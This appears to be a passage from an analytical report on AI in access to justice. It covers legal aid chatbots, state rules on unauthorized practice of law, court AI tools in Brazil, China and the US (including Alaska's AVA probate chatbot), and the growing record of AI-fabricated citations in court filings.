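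Chien's example is Rasa, an expungement service that a legal aid lawyer founded in Utah. As Chien recalled the founder's account, Rasa served about 10,000 people in its first year, while all of Utah's legal aid had served only hundreds the year before. The difference is impressive, but it is in people served, not records cleared. Expungement also suits software unusually well, since eligibility follows fixed rules and Rasa could work with the state to get data. Eviction cases involve an opposing landlord and disputed facts, so a tool for tenants would probably not grow as easily.

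Building such tools also takes longer than one might expect from the Arizona chatbots. The Stanford Legal Design Lab runs a course in which students build AI tools with legal aid organizations. After six months of work in 2026, the lab reported good progress but found that the projects needed much more work before even a pilot. Prototypes are now easy to make, and most of the effort goes into making them reliable.

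The voluntary "seal of approval" would help people tell a reliable legal aid bot from a poor one. Chien reasons that the public already uses AI for legal questions without a lawyer and will continue to do so. For the seal to be meaningful, someone would have to check the bot's answers against the law, and check them again whenever the law or the underlying model changed. The seal would not help people who ask a general chatbot instead, unless they knew to look for the seal.

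### Changing the rules on legal advice

Tools for the public run into the rules on unauthorized practice of law, because a useful tool soon gives advice. NCSC's *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a policy paper from the National Center for State Courts, offers states three options. They can permit AI tools that pass a review, set up a sandbox like Utah's, or narrow the definition so that people without a license break the rules only if they present themselves as lawyers. Some states already had rules that leave room for software:

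| State | What the rule allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Advice and document preparation by people without a license | They do not claim to be lawyers |
| Texas | Legal software | A clear notice that it does not replace a lawyer's advice |
| North Carolina | Websites that complete legal documents from a user's answers | A lawyer has reviewed every template; the company registers with the state bar and accepts liability |
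| Utah | Legal services, including advice, from companies in the sandbox | Companies report detailed data, including data on harm to consumers |

Some of these rules fit generative AI badly. North Carolina's exemption grew out of a dispute with the online document company LegalZoom, and it requires a lawyer to review every part that could appear in a finished document. A lawyer can do this for a form with blanks, but an LLM writes new text for each user. Texas's notice requirement, by contrast, is too easy to meet. The Arizona expungement bot produced a notice and still gave advice.

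More recently, Colorado's regulators adopted a non-prosecution policy with AI in mind, stating publicly which uses of legal technology they will not pursue as unauthorized practice. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, recommends this approach to other states in its September 2026 toolkit, *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*. A regulator can adopt such a policy quickly and revise it as the technology changes, while formal rulemaking can take years. But the policy covers only the regulator's own actions. NCSC points out that lawyers and bar associations can also sue over unauthorized practice, and that these suits often worry companies at least as much as prosecution does. Where state law allows such suits, a regulator's promise may not reassure a small nonprofit.

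Many lawyers want to keep the rules. Richard Lewis, then president of the New York State Bar Association, told Poggio that non-lawyers lack the required education, are not bound by a code of ethics and have no duty to represent a client effectively. He called experiments with limited services from non-lawyers "an abject failure". He relied mostly on foreign research about who may own law firms, which has little to do with chatbots. The legal ethics scholar Stephen Gillers called bar associations' resistance to licensing non-lawyers for limited work "unconscionable".

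Bar groups have also continued to insist on human judgment when lawyers use AI. A New York City Bar committee concluded in August 2026 that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Robert (2026) reported in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that the Florida Bar proposed in December that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, should never take depositions or negotiate claims. Both positions concern lawyers' use of AI, so neither would stop a tenant from asking a chatbot for advice.

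Lewis's point about duties, which Simshaw also makes, is the best argument for the rules. A lawyer who gave a tenant the Arizona bot's wrong appeal deadline could face a malpractice claim, but a chatbot's maker might not. However, a state could impose such duties without banning the tools, as North Carolina does by forbidding document websites from disclaiming liability.

NCSC also observes that states rarely enforce the rules and that complaints often come from lawyers rather than from people who received bad advice. This pattern suggests that the rules partly protect lawyers from competition. It is weak evidence that bad advice is rare, since a tenant who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may never learn that the chatbot was wrong. Utah's reporting requirement should reveal some of these cases, although a company can report only the harm it knows about.

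## What courts and litigants have done with AI since 2024

Courts already give the public legal information, so they can offer a chatbot without waiting for states to change their rules on unauthorized practice. In her third work, Chien and her co-authors, Brazilian federal judge Isabela Ferrari and Berkeley law student Niyati Narang, examine what courts in Brazil, China and the United States have done with AI. The article appeared in 2026 with a 2025 copyright date.

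In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) divide the work of courts into judging, management and dealing with the public. Judging includes legal research and drafting decisions, and management includes scheduling hearings and sorting documents. Self-represented litigants mostly encounter AI in the court's dealings with the public, although a tool for judges can help them too.

### Brazil, China and the United States

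Brazil's National Council of Justice sets technology policy for almost every court in the country. By 2021, 97.2% of new cases were electronic. The council's CODEX database combines more than 337 million proceedings from systems that had trouble exchanging data, which gives developers national records to work with. Courts must also register their AI tools on a national platform, and riskier tools face stricter rules.

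In 2014, China's Supreme People's Court told courts to publish their decisions, and a public website now holds more than 160 million documents. In 2024, the court introduced FaXin, a national AI model for legal work. The United States, by contrast, has 15,000 to 17,000 state and municipal courts with no common policy for buying or using AI. More than 50 courts are reportedly testing AI tools, mostly in scattered local pilots.

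Ferrari and colleagues credit central leadership and shared records for the wide use of AI in Brazil and China. That is plausible, but other differences between countries could matter as much. Brazilian judges, for example, each close more than 2,000 cases a year on average, which gives them a strong reason to want help. The article praises Brazil's current rules on AI in courts, which Ferrari helped draft.

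The explanation fits tools for judges better than tools for the public. Brazil's public chatbots came from individual federal courts acting on their own, much as in the United States. One of them, Justa, belongs to a single trial court in Rio de Janeiro. It gives people updates on their cases and explains the next procedural step, at any hour, on WhatsApp and Instagram.

China's main public example is a "mobile micro court" inside the messaging app WeChat. Parties prove their identity by facial recognition, then message the judge, upload evidence and sign documents on their phones. This saves them a trip to court but does not help them decide what to argue. FaXin offers the public advice on their own situations, which US courts avoid giving.

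FaXin also alerts supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. If judges follow the model to avoid these alerts, its advice to litigants will look accurate whether or not it is legally correct.

### American chatbots for the public

Some of the US tools that Ferrari and colleagues list mainly help people navigate a website, while others use generative AI to write an answer to each question.

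| Tool | Who offers it | Introduced | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDI | Courts in Miami | 2022 | Answers common questions, mostly on family cases, and directs people to forms and web pages |
| LIA | Legal Aid of North Carolina | 2024 | Writes answers in English and Spanish on matters such as housing, child custody and consumer law |
| Nevada's chatbot | Nevada's state court administration | 2025 | Offers guidance in more than 50 languages |
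| AVA | Alaska Court System | 2026 | Writes answers about probate from the court's own web pages |

The division is not sharp. SANDI came out before ChatGPT, but Samuel Thumma, an Arizona appeals judge who wants courts to do more with AI, lists it among the newer generative tools in *Judges On AI* (2026).

The Miami court reported 94% fewer live chats after it adopted SANDI. This saves staff time, but the figure does not show how many people got their answer and how many gave up. To check answers in the 50 languages Nevada offers, the court there would need speakers of each language who also know Nevada procedure.

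### Alaska's probate chatbot

AVA, the Alaska Virtual Assistant, is the most fully publicly documented of these tools. Alaska has 38 court locations, most of them off the road system, according to the Alaska Court System's *2026 State of the Judiciary* (2026), so getting help in person can be difficult. The court system already had a free family law helpline, where employees explain procedures. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, wanted a cheap chatbot that could do the same for probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property.

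The National Center for State Courts paid for the start of the project. Tom Martin's company LawDroid, which also worked on LIA, built the chatbot. AVA uses what Thomson Reuters describes as retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the court's probate material for relevant passages, and an LLM then writes an answer from them.

The team told AVA, the Alaska court system's chatbot, to use only the court's material, but it still hallucinated. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), when the team asked an early version where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. As with the Arizona eviction bot, supplying the right documents did not prevent errors. Early versions also offered condolences so often that testers complained, and the team removed the condolences.

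To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members asked AVA each question, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then made corrections. Checking 91 answers by hand each time took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to the podcast. They kept some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that people were likely to ask often.

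Sixteen questions are enough to notice if an update breaks something, but too few to show that a chatbot is reliable. If they were a random sample of what people ask, a perfect score would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 17%. With 91 questions, the limit would be about 3%. These figures are only a rough guide because the team chose its questions deliberately, but Marz had said that a tool like this needed to be 100% accurate.

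The project was supposed to take three months and took well over a year. Most of the effort went into checking, and the court will have to keep checking as AI companies replace the underlying models. Computing cost little, about 11 cents for 20 questions under one setup by Martin's estimate. Marz told NBC News that the team had scaled back its goals because it was not confident that a chatbot could do what the human staff do.

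AVA opened to the public in January 2026. It is free and links each answer to the court pages it used. The Alaska Court System's page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, warns that AVA may make mistakes and urges users to check those links. AVA will not give legal advice, review a document or discuss any other kind of case. The court keeps transcripts and may invite outside organizations to audit them. Its page gives no figures for how many people use AVA or how often it is right.

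AVA would help only some of Alaska's litigants even if it worked perfectly. Probate makes up about 29% of filings in the state's superior courts, but the largest group of probate cases concerns involuntary psychiatric commitment, which AVA does not cover. It also does not cover family cases, and in more than 70% of these at least one side has no lawyer.

Experience with a Canadian chatbot suggests that more work can make such tools much more accurate. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that British Columbia's Beagle Plus was right 70% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 90% with GPT-4. It reached 99% after the team improved document search, filtered answers and added legal review. In one early error, the chatbot repeated the common belief that private car sales are always final. Such mistakes are hard for users to spot because they confirm what users already think.

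### Checking default judgments

The Los Angeles court worked with Stanford researchers to develop its tool for checking default judgments. Ferrari and colleagues cite early results in which AI detected errors in up to 10% of cases, compared with 1% for human review. They point out that such a check would matter in evictions, where a landlord may have failed to deliver the court papers properly or miscalculated what the tenant owes.

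The 10% figure is a maximum from a research talk, and some of the errors may be trivial or false alarms. The 4% figure, from the later audit by Worledge and colleagues, covers only serious defects, so it is a better guide to how many people the tool could protect. A court employee reviews the result, which fits Chien's 2024 advice to start where an expert can check the output.

### Fabricated citations

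Most litigants who use AI do so without waiting for a court to provide it. The clearest record of what can go wrong is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The database tracks court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a database of such decisions had more than 2,000 from around the world, most of them involving people who represented themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an earlier count of 712, about 90% of them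 from 2025.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 hallucination cases in the United States alone at the start of June 2026, about 60% from self-represented litigants and 40% from lawyers. Ferrari and colleagues had counted just over 600 at the end of January. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), called it "a scandal" that AI tools had failed so many people who could not afford a lawyer.

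The 60% does not show that self-represented litigants are more careless than lawyers, because nobody can work out an error rate for either group without knowing how many of each group's filings used AI. More than three-quarters of state court claims involve at least one party without a lawyer, so one would expect self-represented litigants to appear often. But many of them never file anything, and many who do only fill in a form that needs no citations.

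The database also misses errors that no judge wrote about. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up a suspicious case, but when neither side has a lawyer, perhaps nobody will. Judges can miss these errors too. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 Georgia appeal over a trial court order that relied on nonexistent cases. But some recorded errors may not have come from AI, since Charlotin often lists the AI tool only as "implied".

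A bigger gap is that chatbots can get more than citations wrong. A tenant who appeals too late because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline, or who stops paying rent on its advice, may never cite a case. None of the errors in the Arizona landlord-tenant tests would have put anyone in this database. The database also leaves out people whom AI helped, such as those who used it to understand a summons, file a correct answer or learn that a claim was too weak to bring. The count shows that the problem is real and growing, but not whether chatbots do self-represented litigants more harm than good.

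### More lawsuits, or better ones?

Stanford researchers examined ordinary filings and found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in 2026 in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in California, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The finding shows how common the practice has become in a place where people probably adopt technology early. It does not establish that people file more lawsuits than before or win more of them.

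These are also lawsuits, so they show what plaintiffs do. The tenants and debtors at the center of the justice gap are mostly defendants.

Lawyers for companies say AI-assisted lawsuits by people without lawyers are increasing. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), attorneys describe a wave of these suits against mortgage companies, with fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, written by attorneys for Law360, also reports a continuing increase. These attorneys see many such cases, but they represent the defendants and notice the bad filings most.

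A rise in lawsuits would be hard to interpret. Since so many legal problems never reach a lawyer, more filings could mean that people with good claims are finally reaching court, or that chatbots are leading people to file hopeless ones. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow the cases to their outcomes and compare them with similar cases from before chatbots were common.

### How courts have responded

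Courts have punished some lawyers severely. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a recent case in which a federal judge removed a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance dispute because three filings contained fictitious citations. The judge also ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Courts sometimes treat self-represented litigants more leniently. Charlotin's database includes a Texas litigant who received a warning in January 2026 for one invented case and one false quotation. It also lists an April 2026 bankruptcy appeal in which a self-represented litigant cited three invented cases, and it records no sanction.

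Courts have also written rules about AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a list of standing orders, local rules and decisions on AI, which had 396 entries at the end of January 2026. Someone without a lawyer may not know that their court has such a rule, let alone how it differs from the rule in the next county.

Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, reports that Marz's team at Alaska's court system drafted a traffic-light guide to show litigants which uses of AI were safer and which were riskier. The team could not make it work because the same use could be safe in one case and dangerous in another, and examples of good prompts sounded like an endorsement. The court instead wrote guidance to help its clerks, librarians and self-help staff talk with people who bring in AI drafts. Marz wants courts to assume that a flawed filing was an honest attempt and to correct it before considering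 punishment.

This seems sensible for someone who did not know that a chatbot could invent a case, though the other side may still have to pay a lawyer to answer the filing. It also depends on staff who understand the technology. When Thumma asks judges at training sessions whether they have tried generative AI, at most half raise their hands, and only about one in ten know whether their court has a policy or have had training. He also cites a 2025 survey by the National Center for State Courts in which 51% of voters expected AI to hurt state courts and 31% expected it to help.

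### Should courts build their own tools?

AVA's slow progress supports part of the 2024 argument for starting early. While the court spent more than a year testing AVA, Alaskans with a probate question could already ask ChatGPT, so the delay did not protect them from wrong answers. The court had not checked ChatGPT and could not see those conversations, whereas it can read AVA's transcripts, find a mistake and fix it for everyone who asks later.

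But this helps only if people use the court's chatbot and it gives better answers than the alternatives. No published test compares AVA with a current general chatbot, and general chatbots have improved a great deal since the project began. AVA's safety limits also make it less useful. A woman settling her mother's estate cannot show it her completed form or ask what she should do, so she may well take those questions back to ChatGPT.

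The other difficulty is time. Alaska needed more than a year for one topic, and a court with fifteen self-help topics could not spend that long on each. Later projects should go faster because much of the work can be reused. Alaska has published its 91 test questions, and a court in another state could adapt them to its own law. National coordination like Brazil's would help, even if each state still had to check its own answers.

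Training staff is cheaper and covers every kind of case, but Butler notes that many courts have no contact with litigants before they file. The default-judgment tool doesn't depend on contact with litigants, so of the court projects described here, it seems the most likely to reach people whom neither a website nor a legal aid office reaches. However, it can catch only the plaintiff's mistakes and cannot raise a defense that the defendant never mentioned.

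Ferrari and colleagues conclude that handling more cases with AI does not necessarily mean that more people get adequate help or that courts gain legitimacy, a caution that applies to all of these projects. Their own evidence is mostly about volume and speed. Cases in Beijing's internet court, for example, reportedly last 40 days on average, with hearings of 37 minutes, but these figures are little evidence of whether the right side won.

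In American debt cases, companies sue and most defendants never respond, so a court that used AI only to process these cases faster would enter more judgments against people who had no help.
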